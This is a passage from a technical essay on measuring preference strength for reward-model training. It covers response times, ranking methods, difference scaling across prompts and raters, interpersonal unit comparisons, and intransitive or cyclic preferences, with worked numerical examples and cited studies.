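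Even matching the spread wouldn't make the comparison fair. Suppose prices are positive when the first output is better, negative when the second is, and average zero. Predictions with the same spread but no relation to the prices will have an average squared error of twice the variance of the prices. Predicting zero for every pair halves that error without using any information about the outputs. Training on squared error, unlike training on choices, encourages predictions closer to zero. A better test would multiply each model's predictions by the constant that best fits them to the prices in separate data, then compare the errors.

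### Response times

Asking for a price adds a question, but software can record a rater's response time without one. The drift-diffusion model is the usual explanation of why response time might reveal strength of preference. It assumes that a person comparing two options accumulates noisy evidence, which moves toward the better option at an average speed v, called the drift rate. The person decides when the evidence reaches a threshold A on either side. When the model is applied to preferences, v is often taken to be proportional to the difference in value between the options.

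If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 after one second, the probability of choosing the better option is 1/(1 + e^(−2vA)), and the average decision time is (A/v) tanh(vA). The function tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as vA grows. With A = 1, the model predicts:

| Drift rate v | Chooses the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 seconds |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 seconds |
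| 2 | 98% | 0.48 seconds |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 seconds |
| 8 | Almost 100% | 0.13 seconds |

Drift rates of 4 and 8 lead to almost the same choices, but decisions at a rate of 8 take half as long. In theory, response times could still measure how strong a preference is when choices no longer vary.

With text, though, raters spend most of the response time reading. Two 200-word outputs take about 100 seconds to read, which would hide a difference of an eighth of a second. The threshold may also change between prompts. A rater who is more careful with medical questions will need more evidence and take longer, so a strong medical preference will look weak. A misspelt word that a rater notices at once should produce a very fast choice, perhaps faster than a wrong dose that the rater has to think about. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, fatigue, boredom and differences between people also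 affect response times.

### Ranking comparisons by strength

The ResponseRank method tries to get around these problems by using only the order of the times, and only within groups of similar comparisons, such as one rater's judgments of texts of similar length. It sorts the comparisons in each group from the strongest signal to the weakest and trains a reward model to reproduce that order. It can also use other signals, such as a stated number. The rater can then compress large gaps without affecting the order, as long as larger gaps still get larger numbers.

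Take a group of two comparisons in which the first has the stronger signal. Let s₁ and s₂ be the chosen output's score minus the rejected output's score in each. Training tries to maximize

e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂ + 1) × e^s₂ / (e^s₂ + 1)

The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which always comes last. The first factor increases as s₁ rises and s₂ falls. The second factor is the ordinary Bradley–Terry probability of the second choice. The product is 0.49 when s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, and 0.22 when the two scores are swapped.

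Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each of 10,461 pairs of outputs and called each preference clear or slight. Each reward model learned from one randomly chosen judgment per pair, plus one of several signals of strength. The table shows scores on the RewardBench 2 test, averaged over 30 training runs.

| Signal of strength | RewardBench 2 score |
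|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6 |
| Agreement among the four raters | 55.6 |
| Stated strength (clear or slight) | 53.2 |
| Random | 47.7 |
| Response time | 47.2 |

Response times were no more useful than random numbers, and using them was worse than using no signal. The recorded times included the time raters spent writing justifications and answering other questions, so they were a poor test of the drift-diffusion model. A rater's times correlated at 0.47 with the length of the texts but only at −0.08 with how much the four raters agreed.

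Stated strength added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The method uses strength by pairing a clear preference with a slight one and ranking the clear one higher. Raters gave more slight labels than clear ones, which limited the test, because about a third of the comparisons had no partner and counted as plain choices.

### What agreement measures

Agreement added 3.0 points, but it uses all four judgments of each pair, while the Bradley–Terry model was trained on only one. To check whether the extra judgments alone explain the gain, Kaufmann and colleagues used them as target probabilities in ordinary Bradley–Terry training. This changed the score by half a point or less, so the ranking method itself seems to help. ResponseRank with agreement matched the Bradley–Terry score using about 30% fewer pairs, but it needed 2.8 times as many judgments because each pair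 required four instead of one.

The agreement score mixes consensus with strength. It averages four raters' judgements, counting a clear preference for the chosen output as 1, a slight one as 0.5, and preferences for the other output as negative. Four slight preferences for the same output therefore score 0.5, and so do three clear preferences for one output and one clear preference for the other. The first pair may differ by a misspelt word that everyone noticed, and the second by a medical claim that one rater misunderstood. The score also can't exceed 1, so it can't distinguish a large gap from an enormous one if all four raters call both clear.

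### Correlating distances

Since a higher benchmark score doesn't show that the gaps are more accurate, Kaufmann and colleagues propose a separate measure, the Pearson distance correlation. It takes random pairs of outputs X and X′ and correlates the true size of the gap with the predicted size:

correlation of |Ψ(X) − Ψ(X′)| with |Ψ̂(X) − Ψ̂(X′)|

where Ψ̂ is the predicted scale value. Changing the zero or the unit has no effect, as is appropriate for an interval scale. Neither does reversing the whole scale, because the measure ignores which output is better and so has to accompany a test of order.

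In simulations with 50 comparisons each, ResponseRank raised the correlation from 0.50 to 0.56 when a drift-diffusion model generated the response times, and from 0.53 to 0.68 when a less noisy model did.

Predicted distances between outputs can correlate highly with the true distances even when their ratios are far off. Suppose three outputs have true values of 0, 0.2 and 100, and a reward model predicts 0, 20 and 100. The correlation between the true and predicted distances is 0.97, but the largest true distance is 500 times the smallest, while the largest predicted distance is only five times the smallest.

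Kaufmann and colleagues could use the measure in their simulations because they chose the true values themselves. For real outputs, where Ψ is unknown, they suggest training a Bradley–Terry model on a whole dataset, treating its scores as the truth, and testing models trained on smaller parts of the data against it. That would show how quickly a method approaches the Bradley–Terry scores. But if raters always reject both the misspelt word and the dangerous advice, the gaps in those scores may be similar for the two flaws, and a reward model that correctly made the second gap much larger would correlate less well with the Bradley–Terry scores.

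## Pooling judgments across prompts and raters

In psychophysics, one person usually judges a few stimuli many times. Knoblauch's scale for 11 scatterplots, for example, is based on 990 of his own judgments. Preference datasets instead have many raters and many prompts, but very few judgments of each prompt. Khorasani and colleagues count only one pair of outputs for nearly every HelpSteer2 prompt and for 97% of HelpSteer3 prompts. Wang and colleagues used 17 language models to produce the outputs in HelpSteer3, but only two models answered each prompt.

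A difference scale requires more than two outputs. To fit one, a developer has to collect far more judgments for each prompt or combine judgments from different people about different prompts.

### The cost of scaling one prompt

Ten outputs to one prompt form 120 triads or 210 non-overlapping quadruples. The table assumes each output is 300 words long and a rater reads 240 words a minute.

| Design | Words to read | Reading time | Appearances of each output |
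|---|---|---|---|
| 120 triads | 108,000 | 7.5 hours | 36 |
| 210 quadruples | 252,000 | 17.5 hours | 84 |

Judging outputs also takes time. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark of how well models follow instructions, raters spent about three minutes on each pair of outputs, with a standard deviation of 79 seconds. If the time grows in proportion to the number of outputs, one rater would need nine hours for the triads and 21 for the quadruples. In nine hours, the same rater could compare one pair on each of 180 prompts. Scaling every HelpSteer3 prompt with triads would take about 200,000 hours, or a century of full-time work, even with one rater per prompt.

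Raters would soon be judging from memory, which saves time but violates the MLDS assumption that errors in different judgments are independent. If a rater misreads one output and remembers the mistaken impression, the same error enters all 36 triads that contain that output. Averaging over those triads doesn't reduce the error, whereas averaging 36 fresh impressions would cut it to a sixth. The rater's answers would also be very consistent, so the fitted noise would be low and the confidence intervals too narrow.

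A rater might also give each text a private mark out of ten and answer every later question by subtracting marks. The result would look like a difference scale but would really be a rating scale, with its rounding. Repeating the session some days later, as Junge and Reisenzein did with emotions, would show how stable the impressions are, though it wouldn't reveal the private marks. Using fewer outputs greatly reduces the load. Five outputs form ten triads, which take less than 40 minutes to read in full.

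Reisenzein and Junge recommend difference scaling where the added precision is worth the extra effort, and they don't expect it to replace ratings everywhere. For language models, careful scaling seems realistic for perhaps a few dozen prompts. How much a developer could learn about a whole model from those scales depends on how they can be combined.

### Choices within prompts can't identify the best model

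Whitfill and Slocum start from a developer's preferences between whole models. They call output y better than output y′ for a given prompt if any model would improve, in the developer's view, by answering that prompt with y instead of y′. They prove that no training method can always find the best available model if its only data are choices between outputs for the same prompt.

The proof needs just two models and two prompts. Suppose model A gives the better answer to a medical question and model B writes the better poem. On all other prompts, the models behave identically. Now imagine two developers who agree about which answer and which poem are better but disagree about how much each matters. (The gaps are invented. The proof requires only that the developers weigh the prompts differently.)

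| | A's lead on the medical question | B's lead on the poem | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First developer | 3 | 1 | A |
| Second developer | 1 | 3 | B |

Both developers would make the same choice on every prompt, so their datasets would be identical. A training method that receives identical data has to return the same model, and that model is wrong for one of them. Collecting more choices doesn't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

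The choices in this proof have no noise. When choices are noisy, their rates depend only on the ratio of gap to noise, so the two developers could still have identical choice rates if their noise differed between prompts in the same proportion as their gaps.

The theorem guarantees that a method will fail for some developer, but it doesn't establish how often. When Whitfill and Slocum asked raters which of two models they preferred overall, training on choices still picked the right one in 83% of cases. They also looked for trade-offs in ordinary training by following 100 held-out pairs during a run of direct preference optimization. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some losses might have risen for other reasons, such as overfitting, but the result suggests that training improves responses to some prompts at the expense of others.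 The data contain no information about which of these trade-offs are worthwhile.

Whitfill and Slocum conclude that developers need numerical feedback. Their proof supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because it covers only choices between responses to the same prompt. Suppose each developer can replace either the worse medical answer or the worse poem, as in Suppes and Winet's trades. The first developer will replace the medical answer and the second will replace the poem, so a single choice distinguishes them without any numbers. People can therefore provide some of the missing information about how gaps on different prompts compare by making choices across prompts.

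### A zero for each prompt, but one unit for all

Whitfill and Slocum also work out which features of a scale matter for comparing models. They assume that the developer's preferences are complete and transitive and meet two further conditions, continuity and independence. The value of a model π is then a sum over prompts x and outputs y:

V(π) = Σₓ Σᵧ π(y|x) Ψ(x, y)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model answers prompt x with output y. Another scale Ψ′ ranks all models in the same order exactly when

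Ψ′(x, y) = aΨ(x, y) + b(x)

with a greater than zero. The term b(x) can differ from prompt to prompt, so each prompt may have its own zero. The multiplier a has no x in it, so all prompts must share a unit.

For example, suppose the two medical answers have scale values of 0 and 10 and the two poems have values of 0 and 4. Model A gives the better medical answer and the worse poem, for a total of 10. Model B does the reverse, for a total of 4. If we add 50 to the value of both poems, the totals become 60 and 54, and A is still ahead by 6, because every model answers the poem prompt and gains the same 50. But if we multiply the poems' values by 3, the totals become 10 and 12, and B is ahead.

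A developer therefore only needs to decide whether one improvement is larger than another, not whether a good poem is better than a good medical answer.

Some reasonable developers violate these assumptions. Continuity rules out a developer who would not accept even a tiny risk of a dangerous answer in exchange for any improvement in style. Independence requires that the value of an answer to one prompt not depend on the model's answers to other prompts, which rules out a developer who wants the model to give the same advice however a user words the question.

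The formula also has no separate term for how often users send each prompt. If users ask for poems ten times as often as they ask medical questions, Ψ has to include that factor of ten. A rater who compares two improvements probably thinks about one use of each, so the developer would have to multiply each judged gap by its prompt's frequency afterward.

### Linking the units of two prompts

If we fit a difference scale to each prompt separately, a unit on one scale need not equal a unit on another. If we set the range to 1 on every prompt, the difference between the best and worst poem equals the difference between a correct and a dangerous medical answer, whatever the raters judged. If we instead set the noise to the same value on every prompt, the units match only if raters compare medical answers as reliably as they compare poems.

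More triads won't show how gaps for one prompt compare in size with gaps for another, because all three outputs in a triad answer the same prompt. If we multiplied every scale value for that prompt by ten, the larger of two neighboring gaps would still be the larger. Quadruples within one prompt have the same limitation.

A quadruple with one pair from each prompt links the units of the two prompts' scales. For example, the rater sees two poems and two medical answers and says which pair shows the larger improvement. Adding a constant to both poems' values doesn't affect the comparison, but multiplying both values by a constant can reverse it. The judgment therefore depends on the relative size of the units but not on the zero points, as the uniqueness theorem requires.

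Suppose we have scaled four medical answers and four poems separately, each set from 0 to 1. The medical answers are dangerous (0), vague (0.6), correct but clumsy (0.9), and correct and clear (1). The poems are at 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. Let u be the number of poem units in one medical unit. Three judgments narrow the range of possible values for u.

| Medical improvement | Poem improvement | Larger improvement | Conclusion |
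|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.9, or 0.3u | 0 to 1, or 1 | Medical | u is above 3.3 |
| 0.9 to 1, or 0.1u | 0.3 to 0.7, or 0.4 | Medical | u is above 4 |
| 0.9 to 1, or 0.1u | 0.3 to 1, or 0.7 | Poem | u is below 7 |

Model A gives the clear, correct medical answer and the worst poem, while model B gives the vague medical answer and the best poem. On the separate scales, A leads by 0.4 on the medical question and B leads by 1 on the poem. A's medical lead is worth between 1.6 and 2.8 poem units, so A is better overall by at least 0.6 poem units. Comparing the two leads without converting them to the same unit would make B appear better.

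This works because some medical improvements are about as large as some poem improvements. If the smallest medical improvement were larger than the largest poem improvement, raters would always choose the medical one, and their judgments would give only a lower limit on u. The three-prompt example from the beginning has this problem, because MLDS isn't precise enough to measure a medical improvement as small as the style gap.

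Prompts of intermediate importance could link prompts that differ greatly in importance. If a unit on a travel question is worth eight poem units, a unit on a tax question is worth eight travel units, and a unit on a medical question is worth eight tax units, then a medical unit is worth 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 poem units. Independent errors of 20% in each of the three ratios would put the result off by about a third, a small enough error for many decisions.

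Researchers can also check the links against each other. If a medical unit is worth five poem units and a poem unit is worth two travel units, a medical unit should be worth ten travel units. If it is worth only four in direct comparisons, the raters aren't using one unit for all three prompts, and adding up gaps across prompts makes no sense.

Existing datasets would need more outputs per prompt to be used this way. With only one pair per prompt, cross-prompt quadruples can rank the gaps by size but can't show how many times larger one is than another. Researchers can get around this by comparing bundles, for instance by asking a rater whether they would rather correct one medical answer or improve two poems, then five, then fifty. The number of poems at which the rater becomes indifferent estimates the ratio, provided that each additional poem matters as much as the first.

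### Experiments across videos and across prompts

Mixing pairs in this way comes from research on video quality, where scales for different videos have different units. *Improving Maximum Likelihood Difference Scaling method to measure inter content scale* adds quadruples with one pair from each of two videos and fits everything in a single regression. Seven versions of each of 25 videos give 132,300 possible quadruples of this kind, so the choice of which to show matters.

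In simulations, pairing each altered version with its original took about 27% fewer judgments than the full design to reach the same accuracy. Pairing neighboring versions took more than three times as many, probably because the gaps were small compared with the noise. The best strategy was to start with all the quadruples and repeatedly discard those whose gaps looked most unequal, which took about 40% fewer judgments. The simulated observers compared gaps in different videos as easily as gaps in the same video.

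In *The Relation Between MOS and Pairwise Comparisons*, Zerman, Hulusic and colleagues (2018) did test people, though with ordinary choices instead of quadruples. They compressed five videos to different degrees, had viewers choose between versions of the same video, and fitted a Thurstone scale to each video. Other viewers rated every version from 0 to 100. One scale unit corresponded to 5.6 rating points for one video and 9.4 for another. They then had 15 people choose between different videos, judging which had better quality in terms of compression damage. With these choices included, one unit corresponded to between 6.5 and 6.8 rating points for four of the videos and 8.4 for the fifth. The correlation between scale values and ratings rose from 0.925 to 0.979. Adding a similar number of choices between versions of the same video had no such effect.

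In *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality*, Mikhailiuk, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020) say that a common scale needs three kinds of comparison: within each content, between contents, and with an undamaged original. Researchers sometimes still omit the comparisons between contents. *Streaming across viewing conditions* (2026), for example, scaled each video and each level of screen brightness separately, then gave the original a value of 10 on every scale to make the results comparable. This gives the scales a common reference point, but their units match only if the noise is the same for every video, which the results of Zerman and colleagues make doubtful.

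Viewers can judge which of two different videos has lost more quality because each has a perfect original, so "no damage" means the same thing for both. Text has no such common point, but researchers have tried asking raters to compare outputs to different prompts. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues, 2024) paired outputs from two datasets, one of summaries and one of conversations, and asked raters which output better answered its own prompt. In one case, raters preferred a guess about why a dog was scratching to a refusal to suggest a chili recipe, although each had lost to another answer to its own prompt. When both outputs had won, or both had lost, under their own prompts, raters picked a winner 71% of the time.

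Agreement between two people was somewhat lower than for outputs to the same prompt.

| Material | Same prompt | Different prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 69% | 62% |
| Conversations | 70.1% | 68.8% |

When an output that had won under its own prompt was paired with one that had lost under another, the earlier winner did not win 48% of the time. Bansal and colleagues take this to mean that preferences depend on context, but it could also happen because a strong answer can lose to an even stronger one under its own prompt, and a weak answer can beat a terrible one. They expect comparisons to become very hard when the prompts have different aims, such as a request for a fried rice recipe and a request for help stealing a neighbor's wifi.

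Comparisons of which response better answers its own prompt can't replace cross-prompt quadruples, because they ignore how important each prompt is. A perfect poem and a perfect medical answer would tie, and a hopeless poem and a hopeless medical answer might too. The gap between perfect and hopeless would then come out equal for both prompts, even if the medical gap matters a hundred times as much.

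Comparing outputs across prompts may also give better data for training reward models. Sun and Shen point out that two outputs from different prompts typically differ more in quality than two answers to one prompt, and that raters make fewer mistakes when the difference is larger. In their example, quadrupling the variance in quality raises the share of correct labels from 67% to 78%. Their experiments used a reward model in place of human raters. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) likewise found that cross-prompt comparisons made training more efficient in most cases.

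The argument assumes that raters are equally good at both kinds of comparison, but the lower human agreement on summaries suggests they may not be. Some of the extra difference also arises because one prompt is easier to answer well than another. This gives the prompts' scales different zero points, which doesn't affect which model is better.

No study appears to have asked people to judge quadruples of text with one pair from each of two prompts. The closest is Whitfill and Slocum's experiment, in which raters chose between models that differed on three prompts. If there were only two prompts and each model were better on one, choosing a model would be the same as judging which gap is larger. The raters could evidently do something similar, and the prices they stated usually predicted their choices. But raters might still judge each improvement by the standards of its own prompt, as they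 may when giving strength labels. Asking "Which of these two answers would you rather have fixed?" seems less likely to cause this than asking which pair differs more in quality.

### An even vote

The judgments discussed so far could all have come from one person. Pooling judgments from several raters adds another ambiguity, because very different groups can produce the same votes. Suppose ten raters split five to five between outputs A and B.

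| Group | Five raters who choose A | Five raters who choose B | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Gap of 0 | Gap of 0 | 0 |
| Opposed | A better by 10 | B better by 10 | 0 |
| Unequally opposed | A better by 10 | B better by 1 | 45 in A's favor |

Bradley–Terry estimates a gap of zero for all three groups. For the unequally opposed group, this misses a large total difference, at least if we can add up gaps from different people. For the opposed group, the total is right, but it doesn't distinguish this group from the indifferent one. A developer can give the indifferent group either output, but either one would serve half of the opposed group badly, so it might be better to offer that group both.

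Asking each rater the same question again would help distinguish indifferent raters from raters who disagree with each other. Indifferent raters would change their answers about half the time, while raters with opposing preferences would stick to theirs. Preference datasets rarely include such repeats, but strength labels can help if the dataset keeps each person's label. Indifferent raters would mostly answer "slightly better", while opposed raters would answer "much better", some for one output and some for the other.

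HelpSteer3's rules for combining labels can erase this evidence of strong disagreement. Suppose three raters find the second output much better and two find the first much better, so the labels are 3, 3, 3, −3 and −3. The rules keep the three labels closest to each other, so the combined label is 3, the same as if all five had strongly preferred the second output. If four raters split evenly between 3 and −3, the rules drop the pair of outputs.

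An overall rate of agreement can't show how opinion is divided either. Two raters will agree 67% of the time if every pair of outputs divides people 79 to 21, or if a third of the pairs get unanimous votes and the rest divide people evenly. Raters in the HREF study agreed with one another 67% of the time overall, and between 59.5% and 74.3% depending on the type of task.

Recent studies suggest that raters often disagree for reasons other than carelessness. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared human labels of texts with labels from several language models. On texts that divided people, the models agreed much less often with people and with each other. Random slips by human raters wouldn't make language models disagree about the same texts, so the study attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguity in the texts or the labeling instructions. These were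 classification tasks, though, and people comparing two outputs may also disagree because they want different things, even when they understand both outputs perfectly.

Who the raters are can also affect the result. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared different populations of raters and found large disagreements about individual items that did not show up in rankings of a small number of systems. These disagreements may cancel out in a ranking, but they can still affect a reward model, which is trained on the individual items.

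*AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether a language model can stand in for human raters. In a simulation that pooled a larger and a smaller group of raters with different standards, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, and one that followed the smaller group rarely did. The study recommends separate versions of the test when the aim is to represent each group. A reward model trained on pooled choices is likely to favor the majority in the same way, however strongly the minority feels.

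### Putting people's gaps in one unit

We can add gaps from several people only if the gaps are in the same unit, and no method described so far provides a common unit. If we multiply all of one person's scale values by ten, they still predict the same choices, triad judgments and quadruple judgments. The uniqueness theorem allows a different multiplier *a* for each person. Economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility.

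Kaufmann and colleagues avoid part of the problem by comparing signals of preference strength only within groups, such as one rater's judgments. But they still train a single reward model on all raters' judgments, so its scores combine different people's preference gaps without evidence that the gaps are in the same units.

Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's prices by their standard deviation. They justify this with their uniqueness theorem, which allows any positive multiplier. But the theorem applies to one set of preferences with one multiplier. Using a different multiplier for each of five raters can change which model has the highest total.

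Dividing each rater's prices by their spread is correct if the gaps vary equally for all raters and the raters differ only in the size of the numbers they use. Suppose one rater prices three improvements at 1, 2 and 9, and another prices them at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Division makes their prices identical, which is a mistake if the second rater really cares less about the improvements rather than just thinking in smaller sums.

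The raters must also have judged similar material. In Whitfill and Slocum's training data, no two raters judged the same item. If one rater got medical questions with prices around 100 and another got poems with prices around 2, division would make the two sets of prices equally large and erase the difference the study was meant to measure. With about 5,000 items per rater, random assignment should give everyone a similar mixture. The danger is greater when specialists judge different subjects, as they did for HelpSteer3.

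A few extreme prices can also distort the result. Suppose a rater has priced 99 improvements at 1 or −1, in roughly equal numbers, so the standard deviation is about 1. If the hundredth item is a dangerous answer and the rater gives it a price of 100, the standard deviation rises to about 10. Dividing by the standard deviation then shrinks the other 99 prices to about a tenth of what they would have been.

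Dividing each rater's prices by their standard deviation gives all raters the same spread, whether or not their units match. The combined distribution of adjusted prices has one peak and thin tails, which Whitfill and Slocum take as a sign that pooling causes no problems, but this shape is weak evidence that the units match.

With a shared anchor, we express every rater's gaps as multiples of the same reference improvement. Unlike dividing by the spread, this gives a unit that doesn't depend on which other items a rater happened to see. But it assumes that the reference improvement is worth the same to everyone. If the anchor is an improvement to a poem, a rater who loves poetry will seem to care little about everything else.

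Using two anchors can expose such a problem. Suppose one rater considers a corrected drug dose worth 50 times as much as an improved poem, and another considers it worth 5 times as much. If we rescale one rater's judgments so that the two agree about the poem, they disagree tenfold about the dose, and no other multiplier makes them agree on both. But even when two raters give the same ratio, one might care ten times as much as the other about everything, and no further judgment of outputs could reveal the difference.

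How a developer should handle this depends on whose preferences the scale is meant to represent. Whitfill and Slocum interpret the preferences in their theorems as the developer's own, so there is no need to combine different people's values. Raters then apply the developer's standard. HelpSteer3's raters did something similar when Wang and colleagues told them to penalize answers in the wrong language and to check whether code had enough comments. The developer can decide what each anchor is worth, train raters on it, and treat departures from it as errors.

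If the scale is supposed to represent users, the developer has to decide how much each person's preferences count. Dividing each person's ratings by their spread can then be defended as a voting rule that stops people from gaining influence by giving larger numbers. Someone who cares deeply about the outputs gets about as much say as someone who hardly cares. A developer may consider this fair, but it doesn't measure how strongly either person feels.

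## Outputs that differ in several respects at once

Difference scaling gives each output one number, but two answers to the same prompt can differ in accuracy, completeness, tone, length and safety. One number can still combine these attributes, just as people can put a single price on a house while caring about both its size and its location. But if the importance of an attribute depends on which two outputs the rater is comparing, no set of scale values can reproduce the rater's judgments.

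### When the weights depend on the pair

Suppose a question has four answers: one correct and clear, one correct but clumsy, one wrong but clear, and one wrong and clumsy. If two answers differ in accuracy, a rater ignores style and rates the gap as 10. If they are equally accurate, the rater judges by style and rates the gap as 4. The scale that best fits these ratings by least squares gives the answers values of 12, 10, 2 and 0, in that order. The last column of the table shows the gaps between these values.

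| Better answer | Worse answer | Rater's gap | Gap on the closest scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, clear | Correct, clumsy | 4 | 2 |
| Wrong, clear | Wrong, clumsy | 4 | 2 |
| Correct, clear | Wrong, clear | 10 | 10 |
| Correct, clumsy | Wrong, clumsy | 10 | 10 |
| Correct, clear | Wrong, clumsy | 10 | 12 |
| Correct, clumsy | Wrong, clear | 10 | 8 |

The rater's choices put the answers in a consistent order, but the gaps don't add up. The rater judges the clear correct answer to be 4 better than the clumsy correct one, and the clumsy correct one to be 10 better than the clear wrong one. The gap between the clear correct and clear wrong answers should therefore be 14, but the rater puts it at 10. The scale that fits these gaps most closely halves the value of style, which could mislead a developer who adds gaps across prompts. Suppose model A is correct on one prompt where model B is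 wrong, and B is clearer on three prompts where both are correct. B wins 12 to 10 on the rater's gaps but loses 10 to 6 on the scale.

A standard MLDS experiment would miss the problem, because a scale of 0, 4, 14 and 18 reproduces this rater's answer to every triad and to the one quadruple that experimenters would normally show. To detect it, they would have to ask whether the gap between "correct, clear" and "wrong, clumsy" is larger than the gap between "correct, clumsy" and "wrong, clear". The first gap must be larger on any scale that puts clear answers above clumsy ones. Experimenters leave such questions out because the answer seems obvious, but this rater would call the two gaps equal.

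Weights that change from one prompt to another are less of a problem, because each user could still have a consistent scale for each prompt. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) finds that accuracy matters most when users choose between responses, but that its value varies across prompts and users.

### Tversky's gambles

Choices can also form a cycle when a rater's weights change from one comparison to the next. Suppose answer X has four factual errors, Y has three and Z has two, but X is the best written and Z the worst. A rater who overlooks a difference of one error will choose the better-written answer, preferring X to Y and Y to Z. A difference of two errors is harder to miss, so the same rater prefers Z to X.

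Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, called this rule a lexicographic semiorder and designed five gambles to elicit it. The first offered a 7/24 chance of $5.00. In each later gamble, the chance was 1/24 higher and the prize 25 cents lower, so the last offered an 11/24 chance of $4.00. The average winnings rose from $1.46 to $1.83 across the five. People saw the prize as a number but the chance only as a sector of a disc, so a difference of 1/24 was easy to disregard.

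Tversky screened 18 Harvard students using gambles ordered so that the prize fell as the chance of winning rose. He kept the eight who mostly chose the larger prize between neighboring gambles but the better chance of winning between the first and last. Over five weekly sessions, these students chose between each pair of gambles 20 times. One student preferred each gamble to the next in 75% to 85% of choices, but preferred the last gamble to the first in 85%. Majority choices formed a cycle for six of the eight students, and Tversky's test rejected transitivity for five of them.

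In another experiment, 36 students chose between college applicants described by their percentile ranks in intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky kept 15 of the students and spaced the profiles for each one according to the differences in ability that the student had seemed to ignore. Their choices formed a cycle in 31% of all sets of three applicants, compared with the 20% he expected if their preferences were transitive but they sometimes chose inconsistently. None of the students had noticed the cycles, and one who saw the record said it must have been a mistake.

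These experiments show that cycles can happen, but they don't show that cycles are common, because Tversky selected both the people and the items. Small changes to the items also affected how many people showed the pattern. When 36 other students each judged three sets of gambles, 13 showed the pattern with the original set, but only six did when the chances were twice as far apart.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, report that a 1985 reanalysis with the correct distribution left only one of Tversky's violations of transitivity significant, although a 2005 Bayesian analysis supported his conclusion. In three new tests, Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices fit any lexicographic semiorder. However, Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries for which a cycle can be the most common pattern.

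Tversky also proved a more general result about people who compare two items one attribute at a time, convert each difference into an advantage, and add up the advantages. If every advantage is proportional to the difference, this is the same as giving each item a total and comparing totals. But with three or more attributes, if even one advantage isn't proportional, the person's preferences must form a cycle among some of the possible items. A rater who disregards small differences in accuracy but takes large ones seriously will therefore contradict themselves on some set of possible outputs, though those outputs may never be produced.

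Tversky expected people to give each item an overall value when they see items one after the other, and to compare items attribute by attribute when the display is arranged by attribute. If he was right, a rater who reads two whole answers is more likely to judge them on a single scale than one who fills in a form comparing them on accuracy, then tone, then length.

### Cycles that belong to nobody

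Pooled choices can form a cycle even if every rater is consistent. Suppose one rater cares most about accuracy and ranks three outputs A, B, C, another cares about tone and ranks them B, C, A, and a third cares about brevity and ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is the Condorcet paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. No reward model can fit these majority preferences, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) points out, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A.

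One person can produce the same pattern by caring about different things on different days. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test whether choices could come from a mixture of consistent orderings. If they do, the choice rates must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The three raters above pass the test because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, the maximum allowed. Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C only 70% of the time fails, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, even though their majority choices contain no cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues applied this kind of test to 107 sets of pooled choices from earlier studies, many of which were designed to find cycles. Only four sets failed by a statistically significant margin, about as many as would be expected by chance.

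### How often human comparisons of outputs are inconsistent

The best recent evidence comes from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site now called Arena. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) analyzed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of language models, excluding ties and rarely compared pairs. Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores to the log-odds of each pair and measured the cyclic share, which is the share of the variation that no set of scores could reproduce. It was 4.2%. Sampling noise alone would produce an average share of 2.5%, and would produce a share of at least 4.2% less than 1% of the time.

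The cyclic share can be above zero even when preferences contain no cycle. If voters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, each at 73%, the cyclic share is 11%. This is because all three log-odds are about 1, whereas Bradley–Terry requires the log-odds for A over C to be the sum of the other two, which is 2. Xing's result is therefore evidence that gaps, measured in units of noise, are not quite additive. The result concerns whole models, not single outputs. The votes also combine many prompts and many people, which, as Xing acknowledges, can produce the pattern even if every voter is consistent.

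Xing suspects that voters notice some differences more easily than others, which would be another way for weights to depend on the pair. A small effect of this kind can change a ranking. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. Raters choose A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but B over C 88% of the time because C's flaw is obvious next to B. The majority chooses the better output in every pair. But with equal numbers of comparisons, Bradley–Terry ranks items by their total wins. It therefore ranks B first, because B's rates of 40% and 88% add up to more than A's 60% and 60%.

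Nobody seems to have measured how often individual raters contradict themselves on outputs to the same prompt by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences, and the large preference datasets contain almost no loops of comparisons in which such a cycle could appear. The cyclic dataset in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) can't be used to measure how often raters do this, because its creators built the cycles by judging one pair on honesty, the next on helpfulness and so on.

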